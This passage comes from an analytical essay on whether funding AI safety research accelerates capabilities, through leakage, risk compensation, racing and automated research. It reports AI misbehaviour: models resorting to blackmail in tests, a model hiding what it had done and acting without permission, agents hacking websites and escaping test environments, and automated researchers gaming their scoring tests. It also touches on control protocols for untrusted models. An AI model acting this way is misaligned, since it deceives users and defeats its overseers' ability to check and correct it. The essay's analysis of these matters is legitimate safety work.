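| 3 | Stronger models help, but the main result also appears in weaker ones | 32.9% | Tests of whether models would resort to blackmail |
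| 4 | The result needs a frontier model | 2.7% | Training OpenAI's o1 to reason about safety rules |

A study didn't score 4 just because it used a frontier model. The blackmail tests included leading models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, but DeepSeek-R1, which was behind the frontier, also used blackmail in 79% of the main trials. Including the stronger models made the finding more relevant to current products, but researchers could have discovered the behaviour without them.

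Altogether, 64.4% of the contributions scored 1 or 2. The share was lower among papers in the top quarter by citations per year and among papers with at least one author from a frontier company.

| Group | Didn't need stronger models (1–2) | Helped by them (3) | Needed the frontier (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contributions | 64.4% | 32.9% | 2.7% |
| Most cited quarter | 44.8% | 47.9% | 7.3% |
| Frontier companies | 47.3% | 46.6% | 6.1% |
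| Other known affiliations | 70.7% | 28.2% | 1.1% |

Only 13 contributions in the sample needed a frontier model, but seven of those were in the most cited quarter. If citations reflect importance, averaging across all papers understates how much safety research gains from frontier access. But citations also reflect fame, and people may cite a well-known company's work partly because of who published it. Frontier companies were involved in 36% of the papers with known affiliations and 52% of the highly cited ones. Highly cited papers were also more likely to test both open and closed models (72%, compared with 64% of all eligible papers), but hardly more likely to rely only on closed models reached through a company's interface.

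Subfields differed more than these groups did. All 43 papers on theory scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of the 104 papers on interpretability. In evaluation research, 62.5% of the papers scored 3, because a test of what advanced models do is more informative when it includes advanced models. Control and monitoring had the largest share of papers that needed frontier models, at 8.9%. A scheme for supervising an untrusted model is hard to test on a model too weak to get around it.

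This pattern makes it hard for a funder to avoid both leakage and waiting for better models. Pure theory largely avoids both problems, but it may be of little use for the systems that companies are building. Tests of harmful tendencies probably leak very little but benefit from strong models. Interpretability research rarely needs frontier models, but it produced the clearest case of an idea that developers reused in new architectures.

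### How far to trust the numbers

The author presents the results as a description of published research, not an estimate of what capability progress caused. Published papers are also a biased sample. They leave out unpublished work inside frontier companies, where dependence on the newest models is probably greatest, and projects that researchers couldn't attempt because no existing model was good enough. Those projects would be missing from the data even if they made up half of all useful safety ideas.

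The scale also compares each paper with the frontier of its own time. A model that was behind the frontier in 2025 could do things that no model could do in 2020. DeepSeek-R1 counts as a weaker model in the blackmail study, but it was also the product of years of capability gains. A score of 2 or 3 therefore means that researchers could have used a model somewhat worse than the best one available, but they might not have been able to do the same work if progress had stopped several years earlier.

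The results over time suggest that some earlier gains in model capability mattered a great deal. Before 2023, 88.0% of contributions scored 1 or 2. That share fell to 61.3% in 2023 and has changed little since. The fall probably happened because capable chat models had given researchers new behaviour to study. This partly supports Amodei's view that models used to be too weak, although researchers clearly found useful work to do before 2023. The share of contributions that needed frontier models fell from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025, so there is no sign that safety research is becoming more dependent on the latest models.

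Using an AI model to score the papers adds some error, but probably not enough to change the main result. The author had the model score 100 of the papers again under two other sets of instructions, one with a looser standard for dependence and one with a stricter standard. The share that needed frontier models was 5% under the looser standard and zero under the stricter one. The share helped by stronger models varied more, from 30% to 40%. The author also scored ten papers by hand and agreed with the model on only five. All five disagreements were between scores of 2 and 3, and the model gave the higher score in four of them, so the 32.9% figure may be too high. Ten papers are far too few to check how well the model recognises work that needs frontier models.

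### Time at each capability level

*Against racing to AGI* argues that faster development leaves less time to study each generation of models. Because this applies to every generation, researchers make less safety progress in total before models reach any given level of capability. Racing companies also have reason to move people and computing power from safety to capabilities, which reduces safety progress further.

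The argument assumes that other things stay equal, and supporters of faster development deny this. They expect stronger models to make safety research more productive, both as something to study and as researchers themselves (a possibility that needs separate treatment). The earlier break-even example can include both views. Suppose a share d of safety progress comes only from reaching new capability levels, and the rest comes from time spent on research. The safety gained before AI becomes dangerous is then:

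(1 − d) × s × T + d × s × T₀

Here s is yearly safety progress at the original pace, T is the actual number of years until the danger point, and T₀ is the number of years at the original pace. In the example, safety starts at 10. At the original pace, it grows by 1 a year and the danger point is four years away. The table shows the level of safety at the danger point for three speeds of capability progress.

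| Share of safety progress that depends on new capabilities | Double speed (2 years) | Original speed (4 years) | Half speed (8 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 14 | 18 |
| Half | 13 | 14 | 16 |
| All | 14 | 14 | 14 |

Slowing capabilities helps safety unless safety research depends entirely on new capabilities, but it helps less the more safety research depends on them. Leakage also does less harm as that dependence grows. When a grant speeds up capabilities, the only safety progress lost is the part that needed time, so if half of safety progress depends on new capabilities, a grant can leak twice as much before it does more harm than good. In the original example, the break-even leakage would rise from 50 to 100. People who believe safety research needs frontier models therefore have less reason to worry about leakage.

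Nobody has measured d, and it can't be derived from the 2026 study. A paper that scored 3 might have been almost as valuable without the stronger model, and a single paper that scored 4 might matter more than fifty others.

Some of the work that makes AI safer clearly takes time. *Against racing to AGI* gives the examples of passing laws and negotiating agreements between the United States and China, which better models can't speed up very much. Evaluators gain more than most safety researchers from stronger models, but their results do little good if competition forces a developer to release a model that tests have shown to be dangerous.

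### What a pause would mean for safety research

If capability growth paused, researchers would still have all the existing models. The study's author concludes that most safety research could continue, and that a pause would have little effect on theory and interpretability but would slow evaluation, scalable oversight and control. Even the 13 contributions that needed a frontier model used one that existed at the time. A pause would mainly block research that needs models nobody has built yet, and the study couldn't count such research.

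In the example, if half of safety progress depends on new capabilities, a two-year pause adds 1 point to safety instead of 2. That assumes researchers don't run out of things to learn from existing models. Amodei calls these models a gold mine, which suggests researchers are unlikely to run out within a year or two.

Another objection is that capabilities might catch up quickly after a delay. *What are your thoughts on the argument that advancing capabilities could help*, a forum discussion, quotes a version of this argument from a writer who rejects it. The argument is that if people delay capabilities research while computing power keeps growing, progress may come in a sudden spurt later, with too little time to turn the new understanding into safer systems.

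Suppose a two-year pause is followed by four years' worth of progress in three. Models would still reach the danger point a year later than without the pause, but researchers would have a quarter less time with each new generation before the next replaced it. The pause would help research that can use today's models and hurt research that has to wait for their successors. Someone who agrees with Amodei that today's models already show the important problems should welcome that tradeoff. Someone who expects the worst problems to appear only in much more capable systems might prefer to wait until those systems exist before slowing down, if developers could still be persuaded to do so then.

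## Does better safety lead developers to move faster?

Safety research could speed up AI even if capabilities researchers never used its ideas, because developers may respond to lower risk by releasing models sooner or building more powerful ones. In theory, this risk compensation can cancel some or all of a safety gain, or even leave overall risk higher than before. The effect depends mainly on how much safety concerns were restraining developers.

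### A single developer

Driving is the standard example. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Some later studies found little or no such effect.

The economist Philip Trammell's *notes on risk compensation* apply the idea to a single AI lab, using three quantities:

- S is the amount of safety work that people outside the lab have done.
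- C is how capable the lab's AI is and how widely the lab deploys it. The lab chooses C after seeing S.
- k is how much better the lab considers life without AI than a catastrophe caused by AI.

The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S). If there is no catastrophe, the outcome is worth C + k to the lab, and a catastrophe is worth 0. The lab therefore chooses C to maximise:

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

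The best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is less than k. If the lab deploys anything, the chance of survival is then e^(−(1−k/S)). The table gives an invented example in which safety work doubles from 2 to 4.

| Case | Survival before | Survival after, if C stays the same | Survival after the lab adjusts C |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = −1 | 22% | 47% | 29% |
| k = 0 | 37% | 61% | 37% |
| k = 1 | 61% | 78% | 47% |
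| k = 1, and C can't exceed 1.5 | 61% | 78% | 69% |

When k is 1, doubling safety work makes a catastrophe more likely. Safety work lowers the risk of each extra unit of capability, so the lab triples capability (C) from 1 to 3. The chance of survival falls from 61% to 47%, but the expected value to the lab rises from about 1.2 to 1.9. Someone who values AI's benefits as highly as the lab does would welcome the change, while someone who mainly wants to avoid a catastrophe would not.

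The lab undoes only part of the safety gain when k is −1, but that value implies that the lab prefers a catastrophe to life without AI. A limit on C is a more realistic reason for the lab to undo only part of the gain. Beyond some point, a lab may gain nothing from a more powerful system because it costs too much to run. With a limit of 1.5, the lab can raise C by only half, and a little under half of the safety gain remains.

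With that limit, safety work first increases the risk and later reduces it. The lab deploys nothing until S reaches 1. The chance of survival then falls to about 55% when S is 2.5, and rises after that because the lab has reached its limit. Trammell thinks aviation followed a similar path. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so there would be fewer crashes than today. Once flying was common, further safety work made each flight much safer.

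A lab that overestimates its safety takes much larger risks. If k is 1 and S is 2, but the lab thinks S is 4, it chooses a C of 3 and the chance of survival is only 22%. This is the false sense of security that some critics of RLHF worry about. Evaluations can have the opposite effect by showing a lab that its system is more dangerous than it thought.

Trammell doesn't claim to know how large the effect is in AI. His formula for survival is only one possibility, though he shows that several others give the same result. Even where the lab eventually compensates fully, risk is lower until it does.

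### Releases that safety has delayed

One reader of Trammell's notes objected that AI companies were hardly restraining themselves. If they are already going as fast as they can, safety work can't make them go faster, so none of its benefit is lost. Trammell agreed that companies were showing little restraint at the time, but he expected them to show more as systems became more powerful and dangerous.

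Two leading companies did hold models back in autumn 2026. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal in September that OpenAI had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was more capable than its predecessors, but less honest about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without asking the user's permission. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* reported that OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models until it had additional safeguards.

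On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest model (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It wanted better protection against misuse and unauthorised actions by the model, such as hacking. Amodei said the company might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Both companies have made safety progress a condition for going ahead. If outside researchers gave Anthropic a tool that saved it two weeks of work on safeguards, the model could come out two weeks earlier. Anthropic has also limited its own employees' use of the model, so the same tool might speed up its research.

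If a safeguard works, it removes the danger that justified delaying a release, and the public gets a useful product sooner at no extra risk. Problems arise if the safeguard works less well than the company believes, or if the company uses it to justify building something much more dangerous.

Safety work has also helped some releases go ahead. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months, then released it after finding no strong evidence that people were misusing the smaller versions. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. Anthropic's safety policy required those safeguards in such cases, so having them ready probably avoided a delay.

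These cases are weak evidence about the size of the effect. They show that safety concerns can delay a release, but not how much a given piece of research shortened a delay. Most of the information comes from the companies, which may also have had commercial or political reasons to wait. For example, OpenAI announced its delay the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. A better test would compare similar models whose developers got a new safeguard at different times, but there are too few frontier developers to do this convincingly.

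### Developers in a race

A developer with rivals may go faster than it would choose to on its own. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers who buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning a prize, while a disaster hurts everyone. Each developer's safety s is:

s = A × X^α × p^(−θ)

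X is the computing power used for safety, A is how productive that computing power is, and α is how strongly safety responds to X. β is how strongly performance, p, responds to the computing power used to improve it. θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

When identical developers compete, cheaper computing makes a disaster less likely only if θ is below α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and s is 4, meaning the odds are 4 to 1 that a developer avoids causing a disaster. If the developer doubles its computing power for both purposes, its chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 80% to 83% when θ is 0.5, but falls to 77% when θ is 1.5. Safety research that keeps safeguards affordable as models improve could therefore make cheaper computing lower the risk of disaster instead of raising it.

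A small subsidy to one developer can also intensify the race and make disaster more likely. A large enough subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the winner can concentrate on safety. This assumes the prize stays the same size. If a more capable system earned more, the winner would have a reason to keep spending on performance. Helping a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals usually raises overall safety, while helping one that is only slightly more careful often lowers it.

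*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed, which helps them reach AGI first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to end in catastrophe but delays it. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026) explains that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by others, so it may as well try to win.

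In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also reduces the risk of catastrophe if there are few firms, but raises it if there are many. A safety grant to a company can have a similar effect if it frees the company's own money for other uses. The economists find that reducing the number of firms, regulating their resources, binding them to commitments or starting a cautious public project can each help in some circumstances. They also suggest limiting the number of firms while supporting those that remain.

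*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an invented scenario to estimate how much of a safety gain a race might undo. In the scenario, three labs each put half their computing power into capabilities research. They take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The chance of catastrophe during those 18 months is 75%.

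If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs didn't change speed, the risk would fall to 63%. But the labs respond by raising the share of computing power they spend on capabilities research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. By Gan's formula, the 18 months shrink to about 17. For larger improvements in safety research, the labs' response cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. These figures depend on the assumptions about the prize and the danger, but they show that competition doesn't have to undo most of a safety gain.

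Competition might even prevent risk compensation altogether. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models developers who face the same danger of catastrophe whoever deploys first, so the danger doesn't affect when they deploy. Greater risk doesn't slow the race in this model, and by the same logic, making AI safer wouldn't speed it up. The delays in 2026 suggest that the model doesn't fully describe real companies, since they did respond to some risks.

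*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a situation in which better safety speeds up capabilities without adding danger. The model has two firms and a level of safety that rises steadily. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capabilities exceed that level. If the firms keep pace with safety, faster safety research lets them advance more quickly at no risk.

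Faster safety progress also reduces the profit firms give up by keeping to the safe level. Suppose profits would grow by 10% a year if both firms raced, and going beyond the safe level carried a constant yearly risk of disaster. If safety advanced at half of racing speed, both firms would do better keeping to the safe level than racing once that risk exceeded 5%. If safety advanced at four fifths of racing speed, the threshold would fall to 2%. But each firm could still gain by getting ahead of the other, so they may race however fast safety research goes.

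### Does safety research put reckless developers ahead?

So far, the models have mostly treated developers as equally willing to use new safety methods. The 2026 forum post *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that safety research can backfire because some developers ignore it. ("P(doom)" means the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) It has four premises:

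- Developers with more capable AI improve it faster.
- Careful developers advance more slowly than reckless ones.
- Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
- Without strong policy work, careful developers adopt more new safety measures than reckless ones.

If researchers show that models need more tests, careful developers run them and fall behind. Reckless developers skip them, attract more investment and use their better models to increase their lead. The post therefore argues that when policy is weak, strong safety research is worse than weak safety research. It favors strong research combined with rules that bind everyone.

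Leads may grow in this way, but the post acknowledges that the top developers have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety. A small lead is hard to keep because competitors can hire one another's staff and copy published methods, and the argument works only if keeping a lead becomes easier.

The post's author thinks the claim that careful developers are slower may be the weakest one. The delay at Anthropic supports it, but safety failures also cause delays. OpenAI paused training after its AI agents accessed government websites without authorisation, among other things. Some business customers may also prefer a supplier that is less likely to leak their data. These pressures help careful developers most when the failures are visible and expensive.

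A reckless developer is probably more dangerous than a careful one with equally capable AI. Whether it matters who is ahead depends on which systems could cause a catastrophe. In an invented example, a careful developer has a one-month lead and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, while its reckless rival has a 20% chance. A new test lowers the careful developer's risk to 8% but delays it by two months, so the rival finishes first. If only the first system can cause a catastrophe, the test doubles the risk from 10% to 20%. If each developer is a separate danger, the test lowers the combined risk from 28% to about 26%. Jensen and colleagues considered both possibilities, but nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

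Developers adopt some kinds of safety research more unevenly than others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, partly because safety is hard to separate from product quality, but that they neglect research on the most catastrophic risks. RLHF became standard because it made products better, whereas a reckless company gains little commercially from an expensive test for a rare catastrophe.

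The argument is therefore strongest against research that identifies new precautions requiring a lot of time or money, and weakest against research that reduces what existing precautions require. A faster test could help careful developers catch up. Reckless developers may also adopt a safety method if it improves their products, so the product benefits that cause leakage can also make adoption less uneven.

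The post also predicts that reckless developers will accelerate, but rivals may respond to restraint by slowing down. In Gan's three-lab model, when one lab cuts capabilities research almost to zero, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If the prize for winning were smaller, however, rivals would respond to slight restraint by speeding up. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a credible commitment by one firm can slow the others. Rivals have to believe the commitment, so quietly adopting a new test might not have the same effect.

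### Fewer warning signs

Safety work also changes what people learn about the danger. An accident that does limited damage may persuade companies to spend more on safety and governments to regulate. Preventing it protects the people it would have harmed, but it may also remove the pressure for stronger measures. Some people therefore argue that safety work should be judged by its effects after companies, governments and the public have adjusted to it.

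Events in the summer of 2026 give this argument some support. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and several companies found that models had escaped their test environments. By autumn, companies were delaying models and their leaders were calling for a slower pace. Other causes may have contributed, but these incidents were much more visible than a warning in a research paper.

A $1 million safety project may reduce the total amount of safety work if it prevents an incident that would have led a company to spend an extra $10 million on safety. If the company would have hidden the incident or fixed only the immediate fault, preventing it gives up very little safety work. The effect is hard to predict because a public scare can also lead to poor rules or no rules.

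The argument also applies less once AI systems can take control from people, because people may then have no chance to learn from a failure. Someone who expects such systems soon has more reason to prevent every failure they can.

Safety research can also provide warnings without an accident. OpenAI, for example, stopped a release because internal tests revealed GPT-6.1 Astra's deception. Evaluations and monitoring can make problems more visible if companies tell outsiders what they find. The worry that safety work removes warnings applies more to work that reduces everyday failures but leaves rarer, more serious ones in place.

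### Limits on risk and limits on speed

A binding standard would address uneven adoption, because reckless developers couldn't ignore it. Its effect on risk compensation depends on whether it limits risk or capabilities. In Trammell's formula, if S is 2 and a regulator allows a 5% risk of catastrophe, a lab can raise C to about 0.1. If S then doubles to 4, the lab can double C at the same risk, so all the benefit of the safety work goes into capabilities. If the regulator instead fixes C at 0.1, doubling S cuts the risk from about 5% to 2.5%.

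Johnson reports that Amodei is open to limits on computing power for AI research, but prefers requiring a pause until developers have suitable safeguards. Such pauses would reward companies for improving safety, because better safeguards would let them continue sooner. A limit on computing power would hold back capabilities no matter how good the safeguards were. People who want AI's benefits quickly at an acceptable risk have reason to prefer a limit on risk, such as these pauses, but people who want each safety gain to reduce danger have reason to prefer a limit on capabilities or speed.

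The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, calls for internal controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan estimates that if every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though the labs would race faster. A common rule that slowed all three labs could cut the risk to about 6%, but would lengthen the timeline from 18 months to 69.

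Each company would also need to know that its rivals were complying. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Racing to Ruin* that when firms are slow to notice a rival stopping, they may race until disaster even if each would prefer that both stop. Quicker detection can help, but it also tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first. Safety researchers could make it easier for developers to slow down together by developing reliable ways to check what rivals are training.

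## Will automated research favour safety or capabilities?

Until recently, safety research could grow only as fast as the field could find people to do it. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading companies, so funders can also buy AI labour. In experiments from 2026, AI agents did some kinds of alignment research well and cheaply. But the same agents can also work on capabilities, so automation favours safety only if it speeds up safety research more than capabilities research.

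### AI's share of the research

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from broad instructions while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the estimate as a way for the public to follow what happens inside AI companies. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 broad and narrow categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy rated how automated it was,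 so Anthropic's own models made the main judgements.

Research doesn't become a quarter faster when AI leads a quarter of the work. In a March 2026 survey described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced four times as much with the company's best model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Overall progress also rises by less than output per person, because experiments need computing power as well as labour. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that labour would have to become about five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic had put the requirement much higher, at roughly ten times the gain it was seeing.

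METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models.

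Outsiders can't check much of this. In a study meant to inform the public about risk, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. *When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026 by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, warned that evidence on automation depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release.

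### Experiments in automated alignment research

Early agents had limited success. In 2025, Anthropic built one to find a flaw that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. It succeeded in 13% of attempts, which rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigations.

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents an open research problem. To imitate people supervising a smarter AI, researchers have a small, weak model label examples, then use its unreliable labels to train a stronger model. The aim is for the stronger model to perform as well as if it had learned from correct labels. The score is:

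(trained model − weak model) / (model trained on correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model gets 60% of test questions right, the trained model 75%, and a model trained on correct labels 80%, the score is 0.75.

The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison favoured the agents, because two people working eight-hour days for a week would put in only 112 hours. The agents could also submit as many answers for scoring as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test.

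The best method also worked on maths and coding problems that the agents hadn't used to develop it. But when the researchers tried another of the top methods on a commercial Claude model, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they hadn't drawn enough information out of the larger model. They also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

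Some agents cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. One trick was to change the answer to a single test question and see whether the score went up, which revealed the correct answer. On the coding problems, agents ran the programs to find out which ones worked and ignored the weak model.

In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reported a larger experiment in which teams of five Claude agents worked on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small open model for about half an hour, and shared the result with the others. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours.

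Each agent's score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result its method closed. The researchers combined scores from three to five tests using a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 33%. This discouraged agents from neglecting some tests to do well on others.

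On all ten problems, the agents' best method improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding computing power for training, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher.

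The experiment also gives some direct evidence on leakage. Scores on general knowledge stayed level or rose for eight of the ten winning methods, and scores on maths problems did so for seven. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The tests were too small to rule out chance for any single fall, but there is no sign that these methods made the models more capable overall. The agents had to avoid large losses of capability but were not rewarded for gains. Under a different scoring rule, they might have found methods that improved both safety and capabilities.

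In a further test, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had raised the model's alignment score to 65%, close to the 72% of the version Anthropic released. If this works more generally, each generation of models could help align the next. The test covered only problems that automated audits can detect, and the researchers didn't check whether the gains would survive long training on other tasks.

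### Could the same agents do capabilities research?

The agents in both experiments ran on general-purpose Claude models, which Anthropic's staff also use to build its products. The software around them gave them a place to run experiments, a way to share findings, and a score to raise. If a company replaced the safety score with a coding score, the agents could use much the same setup to try to make a model better at programming.

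Claude is already good at this kind of capabilities work. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Research on how to automate alignment can speed up capabilities even if the resulting alignment methods don't. Wen and colleagues found that agents made faster progress when each started in a different direction, and did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow. Those lessons apply to any research whose results can be clearly scored. The team also published its code and suggested using records of the agents' work, including their failures, to train better automated researchers. A model trained on those records would probably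 improve at capabilities research too. The added effect on capabilities may be small, because AI companies have a strong incentive to learn the same lessons themselves.

### What decides which field gains more

Automation helps most where a computer can check the results. For example, a test can show within minutes whether an agent has made code run faster. Some safety problems also have good tests, and the 2026 experiments used those. But no test can yet show whether a model would remain honest once it was much smarter than its supervisors. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, so alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

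Wrong results may also do more harm in safety research than in capabilities research, where engineers who use the code usually find out if an agent faked a speed-up. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method to get a luckier score. These agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. One that tried harder might tamper with a safety test, and people might then trust a dangerous model.

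Safety research has an advantage because its experiments need less computing power. If AI makes labour cheap, computing power becomes the main limit, and a field with small experiments can use more of the new labour. The August agents could test 150 methods in about 75 hours of training time on one graphics chip, whereas testing an idea for a new frontier model may take thousands of chips. The advantage shrinks if methods that work on small models fail on large ones, as one did when Wen and colleagues tried it on a commercial model.

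The company that runs the models decides what most of the AI labour works on. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, Anthropic spent about 6% of its AI research and development computing power on safety in one week of July 2026. IT之家 reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, so the 6% doesn't measure its total effort on safety. Still, the company could move far more AI labour into safety than outside funders could buy.

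Outsiders can use the models that companies sell, and funders have begun to support this work, for example through a grant to Resolution, which plans to automate alignment research. At $22 an hour, the cost in the April experiment, $1 million would buy about 45,000 hours of an agent's work. But outsiders get the best models later than the companies' own researchers do, and sometimes not at all. Sharing research tools helps outsiders catch up, but it also helps any capabilities team that uses them.

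### Two fields at different speeds

In the earlier break-even example, safety rises from 10 to 14 in the four years before AI becomes dangerous. If automation multiplies the speed of safety research by a and the speed of capabilities research by b, safety at the danger point is:

10 + 4a/b

How far safety research gets depends only on the ratio of the two fields' speeds. If both fields double their speed, safety still reaches 14, but in two years instead of four, so legislators and auditors would have half the time.

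To see where a and b might come from, suppose research speed is proportional to labour raised to some power. Redwood's guess that five times the labour doubles progress implies a power of about 0.43 for capabilities. Safety experiments need less computing, so extra labour might speed up safety research more, with a power of, say, 0.7. The table applies these numbers to four cases in which capabilities research gets five times its original labour.

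| Labour in safety research | Safety speed (a) | Capabilities speed (b) | Safety at the danger point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five times as much | 3.1 | 2 | 16.2 |
| Five times as much, but AI can help with only half the work | 2.0 | 2 | 14.1 |
| Twice as much | 1.6 | 2 | 13.2 |
| No increase | 1.0 | 2 | 12.0 |

In the second case, half of safety progress comes from problems that AI can't work on, perhaps because nobody can check its answers. That alone removes nearly all of safety's advantage. If AI can help with everything, safety needs about 2.7 times its original labour to end up where it would have been without automation. The powers are guesses, but small changes in them affect the result less than whether safety gets the labour and can use it.

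### Catching up or falling behind

Anthropic argues that as AI begins to build itself, automating alignment research is increasingly important if safety is to keep pace. The argument is strongest for a field that is short of people. Copies of an AI model aren't scarce as experienced safety researchers are, so less of a grant would go to higher pay and more to research. Wen and colleagues hope that agents will take over well-defined problems and leave people free for the vague, risky ones that need human judgement.

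A small field also gains proportionally more from a given amount of new labour. Suppose safety has 1,000 researchers and capabilities has 20,000, and AI supplies the equivalent of 21,000 more researchers. If companies divide them in proportion to existing staff, labour doubles in both fields. If safety gets 5,000 of the new researchers, its labour grows sixfold while capabilities labour rises by only 80%.

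Sceptics doubt that companies would choose such a split. Capabilities research earns money, has clearer goals and produces the next generation of AI researchers, so each success makes further investment in it more attractive. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe in *From AGI to ASI* how this loop could accelerate progress, though they think it is unknown at what point obstacles would slow it. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

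Better automated researchers would also help safety, but only after the company had built them and chosen to use them for safety work. If it spends the first six months using a new model to build the next one, safety researchers may always be studying the previous generation of models. Outside buyers could make up for some of that delay on problems with cheap experiments and good tests, such as sycophancy and jailbreaks. They would have much more trouble with problems that appear only in the newest models, or that nobody yet knows how to test.

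## Which funding designs limit leakage?

Funders can try to limit leakage when they choose projects, set the terms of a grant, and agree with researchers on what to publish. Several already use tools that could help, but nobody has measured how much leakage these tools prevent. A rough check is whether each tool would have stopped either of the two best-known cases in which developers reused safety research, RLHF and the research on induction heads.

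### Ruling projects out

In 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) offered $20 million for safety research, in partnership with the philanthropic funders Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), excludes projects that increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics", such as accuracy on standard tasks.

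Under this rule, a team couldn't get a grant for a more accurate image model by pointing out that it makes fewer dangerous mistakes. The rule takes very little effort to apply, and it keeps ordinary capabilities research from passing as safety research. But the rule doesn't exclude projects that improve safety directly and also help capabilities. The research on induction heads would have qualified, because its aim was to understand models rather than raise their scores. RLHF probably would have too, since on its own it lowered GPT-3's scores on some standard tests.

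NSF even invited methods for improving performance by adapting a system's internal logic. That resembles using interpretability in training, which could leak much more in future than it has so far. Reviewers judged proposals by NSF's two usual criteria and four extra ones, on the system's components, the rationale, the safety plan and how the team would validate its results. None of these covers effects on capabilities, so reviewers had no particular reason to look for leakage in a proposal that met the scope rule.

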